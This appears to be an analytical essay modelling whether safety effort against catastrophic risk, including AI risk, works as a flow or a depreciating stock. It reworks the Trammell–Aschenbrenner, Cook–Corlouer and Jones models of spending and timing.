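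In the simple version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rises until t* and turns down on the day the planner first gives up some consumption. With a stock, spending and protection are different things. The hazard grows each year by ε times the growth of consumption, minus η times the growth of the stock K, and the stock grows at M ÷ K − d. The hazard therefore peaks when

M ÷ K = d + (ε ÷ η) × growth of consumption

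With ε = 2, η = 1 and consumption growing at 2 percent a year, the danger from consumption grows by 4 percent a year. If the stock of safety knowledge shrinks by 5 percent a year without new spending, the hazard keeps rising until yearly safety spending exceeds 9 percent of that stock.

Suppose safety spending is a small part of the economy and has always grown by 2 percent a year. Society then becomes more worried, and spending starts growing by 6 percent a year. If safety is a flow, protection grows faster than danger and the hazard starts to fall immediately. If it is a stock, the hazard keeps rising for a while.

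| Knowledge lost each year, d | Years until the hazard peaks | Further rise in the hazard before the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4 | 4% |
| 5% | 9 | 8% |
| 0 | 23 | 26% |

The longer knowledge lasts, the longer the lag, because a durable stock is large compared with any one year's spending. A model with this lag also fits the last century better than the simple flow model does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner had to alter their hazard function to get a period in which safety effort and hazard both rise, but a stock model can produce one without that change.

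### When would a planner start?

The lag pushes the peak back, but a planner who sees it coming can start earlier. Compare two ways of buying the same total amount of protection. Guards give one unit for one year. Research gives that unit spread thinly over many years, starting at d units a year and shrinking at rate d. If the hazard that a unit of protection removes grows by b percent a year, research is worth

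d ÷ (d + ρ − b)

times as much as guards, where ρ is the discount rate. With d at 5 percent, ρ at 2 percent and b at 4 percent, research is worth about 1.7 times as much, since most of its protection arrives when there is more danger to remove. The planner would start about seven years before it became worthwhile to hire guards. If danger grew by 6 percent a year, the head start would be about 18 years. These are upper limits, because danger doesn't rise at the same pace forever. And if b were below ρ, impatience would win and research would be worth less than guards.

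The early start also depends on a limit to how much society can learn in a year. A planner who could buy any amount of knowledge at any time would wait, because people grow richer and mind the sacrifice less each year. With the first set of numbers, that planner would start about ten years after the flow planner and then catch up almost at once. So the peak can come earlier or later than in the flow model, and it comes earlier if danger grows fast, learning is slow and someone acts on both facts in time. If nobody looks ahead, the time needed to build safety only delays the peak.

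How early to start also depends on the kind of work. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives reasons both for starting early and for waiting. Some research has serial depth, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, which favours an early start. Nearsightedness favours waiting, since it is harder to see what will help against a danger when it is still far off. The comparison model leaves out nearsightedness. In it, research done thirty years too early loses only a little of its value, when in reality it may have addressed the wrong problem.

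### A windfall, and the promise of one

Suppose potential consumption is 10 percent higher for one year and then returns to its old path. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas for the flow model imply that if this happens before t*, the planner consumes the whole windfall and the hazard is 10 percent higher that year. If it happens after t*, the planner consumes only about 4 percent more, and the hazard is 2 percent lower that year.

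Suppose instead that safety is a stock that loses 5 percent a year, in a society rich enough to give up most of its potential consumption. If this society splits the windfall as the flow planner would, its consumption rises 4 percent, which raises the hazard by about 8 percent that year. The extra safety spending hardly helps at first, because spending 10 percent more for one year adds only 0.7 percent to a stock that holds 14 years' worth of spending. The addition keeps reducing the hazard slightly in later years, but it takes more than twenty years to offset the first year's increase.

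A planner who knew that safety was a stock would avoid this by consuming almost none of the windfall, because extra consumption can't become safer until the stock has grown. As the stock grew and made consumption a little safer, the planner would allow slightly more consumption, which would use up most of the safety gain. Risk would fall by a total of about 2 percent of one year's hazard, as in the flow model, but spread over decades. If consumption stayed on its old path, the total would be about 10 percent. So the danger of a windfall comes from treating knowledge as though it worked at once, which is a fairly natural mistake in a boom.

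The prospect of faster growth makes the future more valuable, which in the flow model lowers the hazard as soon as people expect the growth. If safety is a stock, the immediate effect depends on how people respond. Suppose the value of the future rises by 10 percent. A rich society responds mainly by consuming less, which it can do without waiting for safety to build up, so the hazard falls by about 7 percent immediately, just as in the flow model.

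A society that still spends little on safety has less to gain from restraint and responds to good news about growth mainly by spending more on safety. In the flow version of the comparison model, it raises its safety budget by about 5 percent, and the hazard immediately falls by about 5 percent. If it makes and sustains the same increase in the stock version, the hazard is only 0.3 percent lower after a year and 2.4 percent lower after ten, so people living through a dangerous decade would get about half the benefit by the end of it.

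### The cost of past neglect

Take a society that neglected safety research and now holds half the knowledge that steady spending would have given it. From today it spends what it should have been spending all along. Let η be 1 and let the hazard with a full stock be 0.1 percent a year, so that this society starts at 0.2 percent. The shortfall shrinks at a rate of d + g, so it halves every ln 2 ÷ (d + g) years. Adding up the hazard above the normal level gives

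extra cumulative risk = 0.1% × ln 2 ÷ (d + g)

If the society starts with a different share of the proper stock, ln(1 ÷ share) replaces ln 2. The table uses growth of 2 percent a year.

| Knowledge lost each year, d | Shortfall halves in | Extra risk, starting at half the stock | Extra risk, starting at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 3% | 14 years | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| 0 | 35 years | 3.5% | 11.5% |

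In the flow model, every entry in the last two columns would be zero, because the hazard returns to normal as soon as the policy does. At d = 3 percent, starting with half the stock adds as much risk as 14 extra years at the normal hazard. That is slightly more risk than the ten-year leap in technology removes in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example.

Past neglect does more harm when safety knowledge lasts longer. If safety methods go out of date within a few years, little of what earlier generations could have learned would still be useful.

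The neglectful society could also protect itself by consuming less while it rebuilds. In the comparison model, the best response of a rich society with half the proper stock is to consume 24 percent less than it otherwise would. The hazard then starts at 0.115 percent instead of 0.2 percent, and at d = 3 percent the extra cumulative risk drops from 1.4 percent to about 0.24 percent. Most of the harm from neglect is then lost consumption. Voters seem unlikely to accept such a large cut because earlier generations didn't fund research, so 1.4 percent is probably the better guide to the extra risk.

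### Why money may not close the gap

At d = 3 percent, the missing half of the stock equals ten years of normal safety spending. If safety normally takes 1 percent of output, society could spend that much in one year by using a tenth of its output. This assumes that ten times the money buys ten times the knowledge, which is rarely true of rushed research.

With Aschenbrenner's exponent of 0.3 on the number of scientists, doing ten years' worth of learning in one year would take about 2,150 times the usual number. Ten times the usual number would double the speed of learning, close the gap in about eight years, and cut the extra risk from 1.4 to 0.3 percent, if that many scientists could be found.

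A small stock can slow the recovery. Under Aschenbrenner's rule for ideas, a society with half the stock has fewer ideas to build on and learns at 56 percent of the normal speed. If its budget stays normal and the proper stock still grows by 2 percent a year, the extra cumulative risk at d = 3 percent is about 10 percent, roughly seven times the figure in the table.

Recent models of AI development include a similar limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint in AI, assumes that half of a laboratory's safety learning doesn't depend on the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Quadrupling that share doubles the other half, so learning is only 1.5 times as fast overall. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety still needs 2.9 months for each halving of the hazard.

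That paper calculates what it would take to keep the monthly hazard under a fixed ceiling. Without safety research, the hazard of the final AI system in its scenario is 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve it 5.8 times. That takes at least 17.2 months even if the laboratory does nothing else, so a developer that waits until the system is nearly ready can't quickly get back under the ceiling by spending more. The research speeds come from forecasters' judgements of risk, because nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

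### Cook and Corlouer's model of spending on AI safety

The most detailed attempt to turn this kind of reasoning into a budget is Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). It asks how fast philanthropic funders should spend the money they have set aside for the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. In the model, AGI arrives once, at an uncertain date, rather than posing a hazard every year, and the outcome depends on how prepared the world is on that day.

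Funders in the model hold three stocks. Money earns a return, which starts at 20 percent a year (because the community of donors was growing) and falls towards 8.5 percent. Research includes technical knowledge and trained people. Influence is the degree of control that safety-minded people have over how companies and governments develop AGI. In the central case, research changes by

change in research over the year = spending^0.3 − 3% of the existing stock

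so doubling the budget raises the year's output by 23 percent. Returns on influence diminish faster, with an exponent of 0.2. Influence also wears off at 25 percent a year, and the price of acquiring it rises as competitors join in. Research and influence together determine preparedness, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. It starts at 10 percent if AGI arrives at once.

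The computer then searches for the spending path with the best chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates. The table shows roughly what share of their capital funders should spend each year up to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

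Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3 percent a year, so the recommended rate in every cell is higher. The last row covers the widest range because the curve is S-shaped, which means a small effort achieves almost nothing when the problem is hard. Funders then do best to let their money grow until they can afford a large effort, unless time is short, in which case they have to spend heavily now.

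A second version separates durable assets from perishable ones. Skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge grow over time, and funders can draw on them to do work that helps immediately but fades at 50 percent a year, such as applying safety methods to current systems. The best plan is to wait until AGI is near before doing the perishable work. With a median arrival of 2040 or 2050, funders should use up at most about 3 percent of their capacity on it each year. This agrees with the comparison model, where only lasting protection that cannot be built quickly is worth building far ahead.

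The results rest on about 40 parameters, most of which Cook and Corlouer had to guess. One guess that matters a good deal for the question of stocks is that research loses 3 percent of its value a year. They chose this rate by supposing that between 1 and 30 percent of current research on language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. They spread the loss over 38 years, but 2022 to 2050 is only 28 years, which implies a loss of 4 to 16 percent a year. Other research may last longer, and they allow for rates from 1 to 20 percent, but their central figure still looks optimistic by their own reasoning. Their estimate of available money also counted the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed the month after they published.

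In a comment on the model, Philip Trammell thought its general direction was right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A donor who controls only part of it has to predict how others will react, so the problem becomes one of game theory. He also thought the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numerical results unreliable. His example was the "fire alarm", an optional feature that lets funders learn that AGI is close and quickly spend much of their remaining money.

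During the rush, the exponent on research spending drops from 0.3 to 0.05, so how much research falls depends on the currency unit. A spending rate of 1,000, measured in millions of dollars, yields 5.6 times as much research under the normal exponent as under the rush exponent. If the same rate is measured in single dollars, it yields 178 times as much. Cook replied that the main results leave out the fire alarm. In a later forum comment, he called the implementation "subtly problematic" and said he had not recomputed the results.

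Other readers doubted the size of the recommended increase. One suspected that much faster spending would do harm, for instance by giving donors a reputation for waste, and that funders might already be paying for every project that looked worthwhile. The equations allow for neither possibility, since extra money always buys some extra research. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out other people's research. If universities and companies would produce most of the knowledge anyway, the donors' spending schedule matters much less.

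*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a forum post, presents a separate model that also treats all donors to AI safety research as a single donor. In both models, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is near. The post's rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even when AGI is likely to come soon, while Cook and Corlouer recommend 25 to 35 percent a year when the median forecast for AGI is 2030.

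## Does faster growth still lower total risk when safety knowledge must catch up?

The proof that acceleration lowers cumulative risk depends on protection keeping pace with technology. In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a short counterexample in which it doesn't.

### Safety on a fixed calendar

In the counterexample the hazard is the product of two things:

hazard = A × x, where x = 1 ÷ (1 + t)²

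A is the level of technology and t is time. Here x stands for policies and tools that make the world safer over time, whatever happens to technology, and a planner does not choose it. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k−2). Cumulative risk over the whole future is then 1 ÷ (1 − k) when k is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

With k at 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. With k at 0.8, cumulative risk is 5 and the chance of survival is 0.7 percent. At k = 1 or more, catastrophe is certain. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the direction of the effect is meaningful, and it is the opposite of the flow model's. Even a one-off leap forward does harm, because it increases the danger at every later date without increasing the protection.

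At the other extreme, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has a planner who chooses x based on the state of technology. A stock of safety knowledge is an intermediate case. When technology jumps, the past has already fixed the stock, just as the calendar fixes x at the first extreme. What happens afterwards depends on how society responds.

A boom in investment can raise output within a few years without adding ten years of experience in containing pathogens, and people would still call it faster growth. A defender of the theorem could say that such a boom isn't an acceleration in the theorem's sense, because not everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. But then the theorem doesn't show that this kind of faster growth lowers total risk.

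Even in the flow model, raising the level of technology is equivalent to jumping ahead in time only when growth is steady. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe an economy that barely grows for 99 years and then grows exponentially, with the hazard peaking in year 100. If its technology were a fixed percentage higher from the start, the hazard would be higher for 99 years, and society would skip only a little risk at the end. The rest of this section assumes steady growth.

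### A test for a small leap

In the flow model, the ten-year leap from year 75 of the 2024 simulation simply puts the world in year 85. If safety is a stock, the world has the technology of year 85 but the safety knowledge of year 75, as if it had neglected safety research. If that knowledge normally grows by 2 percent a year and the protection exponent η is 1, the stock is about 18 percent smaller than it would otherwise be in year 85, and the hazard is 22 percent higher than in the flow model at the same level of technology.

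So the leap skips some years of hazard but leaves later years with less protection than they would have had at the same level of technology without the leap. The test below compares these two effects. It uses the same kind of algebra as the comparison model and is not taken from a paper.

Measure protection by S, defined so that the hazard is proportional to e^(−S). An extra 0.01 of S then lowers the hazard by about 1 percent. Suppose S has been growing by p a year, and suppose that after the leap society does the same safety work at each level of technology as it would have done without it. A leap of one year has these effects:

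1. It removes one year of hazard at today's rate.
2. It leaves society short of p units of protection.
3. It therefore raises the hazard in each later year by a proportion p × w, where w is the share of the missing protection that would still have been useful in that year.

The leap lowers total risk only if

today's hazard > p × sum over later years of (hazard × w)

If safety knowledge lasts forever, w is always 1 and the sum is all the remaining risk. In the simulation, today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year and the remaining cumulative risk is 0.43, equal to 430 years at today's hazard. Leaping one year ahead removes one of these 430 years of risk and increases the rest by the proportion p. The two effects cancel when p is 1/430, or about 0.23 percent a year. If protection has been growing faster than that, the leap raises total risk.

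Depreciation changes the answer a great deal, because knowledge that would have gone out of date anyway is no loss. If a share d of S disappears each year, w shrinks at the rate d, so the distant centuries, which contain most of the remaining risk, hardly count. The table uses the hazard path of the 2024 simulation.

| Protection lost each year, d | Weighted remaining risk, in years at today's hazard | A leap raises total risk if protection grows faster than |
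|---|---|---|
| 0 | 430 | 0.23% a year |
| 1% | 116 | 0.9% a year |
| 2% | 65 | 1.5% a year |
| 5% | 26 | 4% a year |
| 10% | 12 | 8% a year |

Nobody has measured how fast protection grows. In the comparison model, when η is 1 and the economy grows by 2 percent a year, protection also grows by 2 percent a year. At that rate, if knowledge never depreciates, the ten-year leap leaves the hazard permanently 22 percent higher than it would otherwise be. The chance of survival falls from 65 to about 60 percent, whereas in the flow model it rises by 0.7 percentage points. If protection depreciates by 10 percent a year, the leap still lowers cumulative risk, by about 0.008 compared with 0.011 in the flow model.

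The test also applies to the much shorter period that the models of AI development cover. In the baseline of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, where safety knowledge doesn't depreciate, devoting a constant 5 percent of computing power to safety research adds about 0.086 to S each month. A jump in capability that skipped this research would lower total risk only if all the risk still to come were less than the risk from about 12 months at the current hazard. That could be true near the end of a dangerous period, but it is unlikely at the start.

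### The same test for a pause

The same calculation applies in reverse to a pause. If technology stands still for a year while safety research continues at its old pace, society faces today's hazard for an extra year but then has an extra year's worth of protection at each later level of technology. The pause lowers total risk in exactly the cases where a small leap raises it.

With p at 2 percent and knowledge that never depreciates, a one-year pause adds 0.1 percent to cumulative risk and removes about 0.86 percent. If protection depreciates by 10 percent a year, the pause still adds 0.1 percent but removes only about 0.02 percent, so it raises cumulative risk overall.

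*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains Aschenbrenner's case for acceleration as accepting higher yearly risk in exchange for fewer risky years. It also suggests that if transformative AI could come soon, several years in which protective technology advanced ahead of dangerous technology could be quite valuable. These claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of acceleration. Faster growth lowers total risk if protection arrives with it, and a head start for protective technology is valuable to the extent that it lasts.

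A slowdown can lower risk without extra effort on safety if society later makes up the lost growth. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft simulates this as a fall in population growth followed by a rebound to the old trend. The hazard dips for a while, nothing changes in the long run, and the chance of survival rises, whereas the temporary boom lowered it. In the pause considered above, technology never returns to its old schedule, so any benefit must come from the additional safety knowledge.

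### Knowledge bought with money

The analysis so far has assumed that a year's worth of learning takes a year, however rich the society is. That assumption is pessimistic, because a society that jumps ahead has more money for research.

In the comparison model, the hazard is h × C^ε × K^(−η), and spending M adds to the stock of knowledge K. Let society spend a constant share of its output on safety, and let knowledge last forever. The flow argument added up risk over levels of technology. Here it's easier to add it up over levels of knowledge:

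cumulative risk = sum over all knowledge levels of (hazard at that level × years spent at that level)

Suppose faster growth makes society 10 percent richer at each level of knowledge. Consumption is 10 percent higher, so the hazard at that level is 1.1^ε times as large. Safety spending is also 10 percent higher, so society passes through the level in 1/1.1 of the time. The risk at each level changes by a factor of

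1.1^(ε−1)

Total risk falls by 5 percent when ε is 0.5 and rises by 10 percent when ε is 2. When ε is below 1, any acceleration lowers total risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion holds even though safety is a stock that never depreciates.

When knowledge depends on the calendar, the factor is 1.1^ε, because the danger at each level is greater and the time spent there is the same. The fixed calendar gives such a bleak result because money grows with technology but time doesn't.

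Research takes both money and time, and the exponent λ in Aschenbrenner's rule for ideas measures how well money can replace time. Money is a full substitute at λ = 1 and a weaker one as λ falls towards 0. If new knowledge per year is M^λ × K^φ, the factor for total risk becomes 1.1^(ε−λ), so an acceleration lowers total risk only if ε is below λ. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for λ, an acceleration would raise total risk slightly.

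In his own simulation, acceleration still raises the chance of survival. Part of the reason is that safety in his model also depends on a flow, the safety goods produced each year. Thirty years of 2 percent population growth instead of 1 percent leave the population 35 percent larger. If the shares of effort stay the same, the extra safety workers produce 35 percent more safety goods from the start, while the extra scientists speed up learning by only about 9 percent. The planner also moves people into safety earlier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that in this older model civilization follows roughly the same technology path, only faster, as their later theorem requires. Population growth roughly meets this condition because it supplies both kinds of scientist, but a surge confined to dangerous technologies would not.

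### A speed limit that rises with depreciation

With depreciation, the result is exact only for a small acceleration and for an economy whose stock has already settled at its normal ratio to spending. Assume also that η exceeds ε, so that the hazard falls while safety keeps a constant share of output. The pieces of the leap test are then:

- Protection grows at p = η × g.
- The missing knowledge loses importance at a rate of d + g, because it depreciates and because the growing economy adds ever larger amounts to the stock.
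- The hazard falls at (η − ε) × g.

Today's hazard therefore exceeds the weighted sum when

(η − ε) × g + g + d > η × g

which simplifies to

d > (ε − 1) × g

The same condition applies to a one-off leap and to a small, lasting rise in the growth rate. If ε is below 1, the right-hand side is negative and acceleration always helps. If ε is 2 and growth is 2 percent a year, acceleration helps only if knowledge depreciates by more than 2 percent a year. With Aschenbrenner's rule for ideas in place of constant returns, the condition is

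(1 − φ) × d > (ε − λ) × g

Each condition also gives a growth rate above which slightly faster growth raises total risk. The table assumes that knowledge depreciates by 5 percent a year and that η is large enough for the hazard to fall at a constant share.

| How society learns | ε = 0.4, as in the 2019 draft | ε = 2, as in the 2024 simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of money buys the same knowledge | No limit | 5% a year |
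| Aschenbrenner's rule, λ = 0.3 and φ = 5/6 | 8% a year | 0.5% a year |

Growth at today's pace is already too fast in the cell with the highest danger exponent and the slowest research. It isn't too fast in the other three cells, although in two of them it could become so if it sped up enough. The sources that supply ε chose its value for illustration, so the table shows how much the result depends on ε but not which cell matches the real world.

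In the flow model, only transition risk can put such a ceiling on growth. A stock of safety knowledge that builds slowly can also create one, even if experiments are harmless.

Faster depreciation of safety knowledge favours acceleration because a society that leaps ahead gives up less knowledge that would have lasted. But when knowledge wears out quickly, the hazard is higher at every date. The conditions above leave out the extra obsolescence that faster growth may cause.

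They also leave out the case Aschenbrenner thought most likely, in which ε is larger than η. Acceleration can then help only if society spends a rising share of output on safety.

### A planner who spends more after the leap

In the comparison model, danger comes from consumption, so a society that leaps ahead can avoid extra danger by consuming what it would have anyway and putting the whole gain into safety. A planner in a rich society does almost exactly this. Long after the peak, the planner's condition, C^(1−γ) = ε × hazard × v, ties consumption to the stock of knowledge. The stock doesn't change on the day of the leap, so consumption doesn't change either. The hazard stays level that day and is lower on every later day than it would have been without the leap.

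After a leap in technology, a less careful society might make the same choices it would have made had it reached that level slowly. The flow model's planner does this, but when safety is a stock, it means consuming more before the protection exists. The table gives the share of the flow model's safety gain that a small leap retains, using the long-run growth rates from the 2024 simulation.

| Knowledge lost each year, d | Society copies the old path's choices | Planner allows for the stock |
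|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 83% |
| 5% | 73% | 95% |
| 15% | 89% | 98% |

Most of the result still holds because the planner shows restraint. Similarly, in Aschenbrenner's simulation, consumption per head grows a little more slowly at the start of the population boom to make up for the added danger.

All of this describes a society already giving up most of its potential consumption, and the present day is a harder case. In the 2024 simulation, today's planner sacrifices nothing for safety, and a leap in technology simply raises consumption. Whether the leap lowers total risk then depends on how soon people start to acquire the missing safety knowledge.

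Safety knowledge has a fair amount of time to catch up. In the unfavourable case where knowledge lasts forever, protection grows by 2 percent a year and society leaps ten years ahead, the leap breaks even if additional research closes half of the knowledge gap in about 26 years, and it lowers total risk if research does so sooner. The deadline is this long because only a small part of the remaining risk falls in the next few decades.

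Meeting it would still take deliberate effort. Learning would have to run about a quarter faster than normal at first, which takes slightly more than twice the usual number of scientists at λ = 0.3. The leap makes society 22 percent richer, but if safety only kept its share of the larger economy, learning would speed up by about 6 percent, which isn't enough to close the gap in time. The wealth effect might close it if people, being richer and in more danger, gave safety a larger share, but they would have to do so promptly and keep it up for decades.

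A society that foresees the leap can build up safety knowledge in advance. Suppose money buys knowledge at a constant rate, knowledge depreciates by 5 percent a year, and people learn of the leap ten years ahead. Raising safety spending by about 44 percent over those ten years would then build all the extra knowledge needed before the leap. In the flow model, foresight also makes people more careful, but their earlier spending doesn't protect them after the leap. If safety is a stock, a predictable acceleration is therefore much less dangerous than a sudden one of the same size.

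### Stopping altogether

The business newsletter 2PM concludes from the flow argument that freezing progress while danger exists "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe." This is still true when safety is a stock that depreciates, but the catastrophe can take a very long time to arrive.

Suppose the economy stops growing today, with the hazard at 0.1 percent a year, and consumption and safety spending both stay constant. In the flow model, the hazard stays at 0.1 percent. In the stock model, safety knowledge keeps building up for a while, because the current stock was built up when spending was lower. It rises from M ÷ (g + d) to M ÷ d, a factor of 1 + g/d. The table uses past growth of 2 percent a year and η = 1.

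| Knowledge lost each year, d | Stock eventually multiplies by | Hazard settles at | Survival after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model | – | 0.1% a year | 37% |
| 5% | 1.4 | 0.07% a year | 49% |
| 1% | 3 | 0.03% a year | 69% |
| 0 | no limit | falls towards zero | 86% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growing economy has about a 66 percent chance of surviving the same thousand years. If safety knowledge depreciates by 1 percent a year, a stagnant economy has a slightly higher chance of surviving that period. Its cumulative risk becomes higher only later, because its hazard stays constant. In the flow model, the stagnant economy has lower cumulative risk for only about 270 years.

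If no safety knowledge is ever lost, lasting survival again depends on whether η exceeds 1. With η at exactly 1, as in the last row, the chance of survival still falls toward zero, though it would be about 77 percent after 10,000 years. With η at 2, all future risk adds up to 0.05, so the stagnant society has a 95 percent chance of never destroying itself, and the newsletter's guarantee fails.

The revised paper makes the more careful claim that stagnation is safe only if current technology poses no existential risk. That remains true in every row, since a 5 percent chance of catastrophe isn't safe. But if the stock of safety knowledge never decays, stagnation can be unsafe without making catastrophe certain.

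Aschenbrenner's draft treats them as the same. But under its own equation for how ideas are produced, a fixed number of safety scientists would keep adding to the stock, which would eventually grow in proportion to t^(1/(1−φ)), where t is time. If φ is 5/6, the stock would still be growing by about 2 percent a year after three centuries and by 1 percent after six.

This matters most for the worlds that the draft calls hopeless, where ε exceeds η × (1 + R). If a society in such a world held its population, consumption and safety workforce constant, its hazard would fall like t^(−η/(1−φ)). Lasting survival would then be possible if η were greater than 1 − φ, which is one-sixth at Aschenbrenner's value of φ. In that case, continued growth would still make catastrophe certain, so the society could survive only if growth ended.

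That reversal depends entirely on safety ideas lasting forever, since any constant rate of depreciation makes catastrophe certain again.

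## Is real safety spending a flow or a stock?

A practical way to sort safety measures is to ask how long their protection would last if all spending on them stopped today. Some of the protection would vanish at once, some would fade over years, and some would continue for decades.

| Measure | Field | If the spending stopped today |
|---|---|---|
| Guards at a weapons store | Nuclear | Protection ends the same day |
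| Locks built into warheads | Nuclear | They work until somebody replaces the warheads |
| Theory of how crises escalate | Nuclear | It remains while officials still learn it |
| Testing sewage for new pathogens | Biological | Detection ends within days |
| Immunity from past vaccination | Biological | It fades over decades |
| Protective equipment in laboratories | Biological | It wears out over a few years |
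| Watching a deployed AI system for misuse | AI | Protection ends the same day |
| Testing one model before release | AI | The findings hold for that model only |
| A published method for training safer models | AI | It remains until newer models outgrow it |
| A ban on a dangerous product | Any | Protection ends when enforcement does |

Smallpox immunity is a good example of protection that fades. Countries had ended routine vaccination by the early 1980s, after the disease disappeared, and most people now alive have never had the vaccine. The world's immunity has shrunk roughly as fast as one generation replaces another. The knowledge of how to make the vaccine has lasted much better.

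The 2024 model treats every ban as a flow. That fits a ban on using something that already exists, because factories can restart when the ban ends. But a ban on developing a technology keeps protecting people after it is lifted, until somebody develops the technology.

### Most programmes mix the two

A city that tests its sewage for disease needs people to collect samples every week and a test that recognizes the pathogen. If the collecting stops, the next outbreak goes unnoticed, however good the test is. The two parts multiply each other, like the safety workers and safety ideas in Aschenbrenner's 2019 model. Judged only by what happens when testing stops, the programme looks like a flow. The stock becomes apparent only when the city wants to start again, because a city that still has the method and the trained staff can resume within weeks, while one that never had them may need years.

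The same is true of testing an AI model before release. The results apply to that model, but the test questions and the software that runs them can be reused for the next one, until models improve enough that they all pass or the questions leak into training data.

Knowledge that people hold in memory can be lost without anyone deciding to give it up. In the 2000s the United States found that it could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank, which some of its warheads need. The factory had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Although Fogbank is a weapons material, safety knowledge can be lost the same way when engineers retire.

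People can also carry a stock from one employer to another. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, joined Anthropic within weeks. OpenAI stopped spending on the team, but the team's published papers stayed public and some of its expertise moved to a competitor. This looks like a sharp loss for OpenAI but was a much smaller one for the world, so the depreciation rate d depends partly on whose stock one is counting.

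### Jones's budget for AI safety

The economist Charles Jones has made the most explicit attempt to say how large a safety budget should be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks what share of income a society should give up to make it less dangerous. His model has one danger, which arrives once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. If society survives that moment, the danger is over. Until then it spends a constant share of its income on safety, and the risk it faces at the end is

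risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^n]

where n is total safety spending over the period, measured in years of GDP. The other symbols are the risk with no spending at all (δ, 1 percent), the part of it that spending can remove (φ, one half), and the share of that removable part which one full year of GDP would eliminate (ξ, also one half). Jones chose φ and ξ without estimating them, and he tries wide ranges for both.

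At these values, each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves the removable part of the risk. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years, which adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. In 10 million simulations with randomly drawn parameters, the best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or very hard to reduce. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these figures.

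Only total spending matters in this formula, so a dollar spent in the first year protects as well at the end of the decade as a dollar spent in the tenth. Safety is therefore a stock that never depreciates within the period. Jones relies on this when he lengthens the period to 20 years, which lowers the best share to 10.2 percent. He writes that "more years of investment can make up for less investment per year". This is true of research but not of guards, who protect only while they are employed.

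The next table keeps his spending of 15.8 percent a year and lets protection depreciate.

| Protection lost each year | Protection left at year 10, in years of GDP | Risk at year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Jones's assumption) | 1.58 | 0.67% |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.75% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.85% |
| Only the last year's spending counts | 0.16 | 0.95% |

In the bottom row, ten years of very heavy spending remove only a twentieth of the risk. A planner who knew the date would save the money and spend it all in the final year, much as Cook and Corlouer advise for perishable work. But nobody knows the date for AI, so if safety is a flow, spending would have to stay at its full level the whole time.

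The gap between the two kinds of safety grows if the danger lasts longer than ten years. Suppose a second decade brings the same risk. With lasting knowledge, society would face a 0.67 percent risk without spending anything more. With guards, it would have to spend 15.8 percent of GDP again, and again in every decade after that. Jones's model has only one dangerous moment, so it leaves out the protection that lasting knowledge provides later.

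Jones's main analogy is a flow. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States lost about 4 percent of GDP, mostly because people cut back their activity when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He argues that an AI risk at least as large could justify a similar sacrifice. Staying at home protected people only while they did it, whereas vaccines kept working. The comparison supports the claim that people will give up a lot to avoid death, but it offers little evidence about what safety research would achieve.

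### Are Jones's numbers too high?

The 15.8 percent is hard to reconcile with Jones's own figures. Spending that much for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values an average American's remaining life, as of the end of the decade, at roughly 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth about 0.4 years of consumption, or about a quarter of the cost.

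The reason seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Its condition for the best share compares the value of life, measured in years of consumption, with the sacrifice. But it counts the sacrifice as lasting one year, when it lasts ten. Solving the condition as printed gives exactly 15.8 percent. If the sacrifice counts for all ten years, the best share is zero at the baseline values and about 2.7 percent in the variant where people also care about one future generation.

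Jones's simpler argument does not have this problem. If a life is valued at $10 million, eliminating a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income, or about 12 percent of income a year for ten years. But spending in his model removes only part of the risk, and at a high price. Lasting protection could change the result, since the same money would also protect people in later decades. Jones still says in the abstract of his published chapter that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

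The economist Danial Lashkari raised a related doubt about effectiveness in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides, misdated 2023, that puts two of Jones's calculations side by side. If a 1 percent increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent, the formula gives about $1,000 a person. The baseline calibration gives 16 percent of $86,000, or nearly $14,000. Lashkari put question marks over the 0.01 figure.

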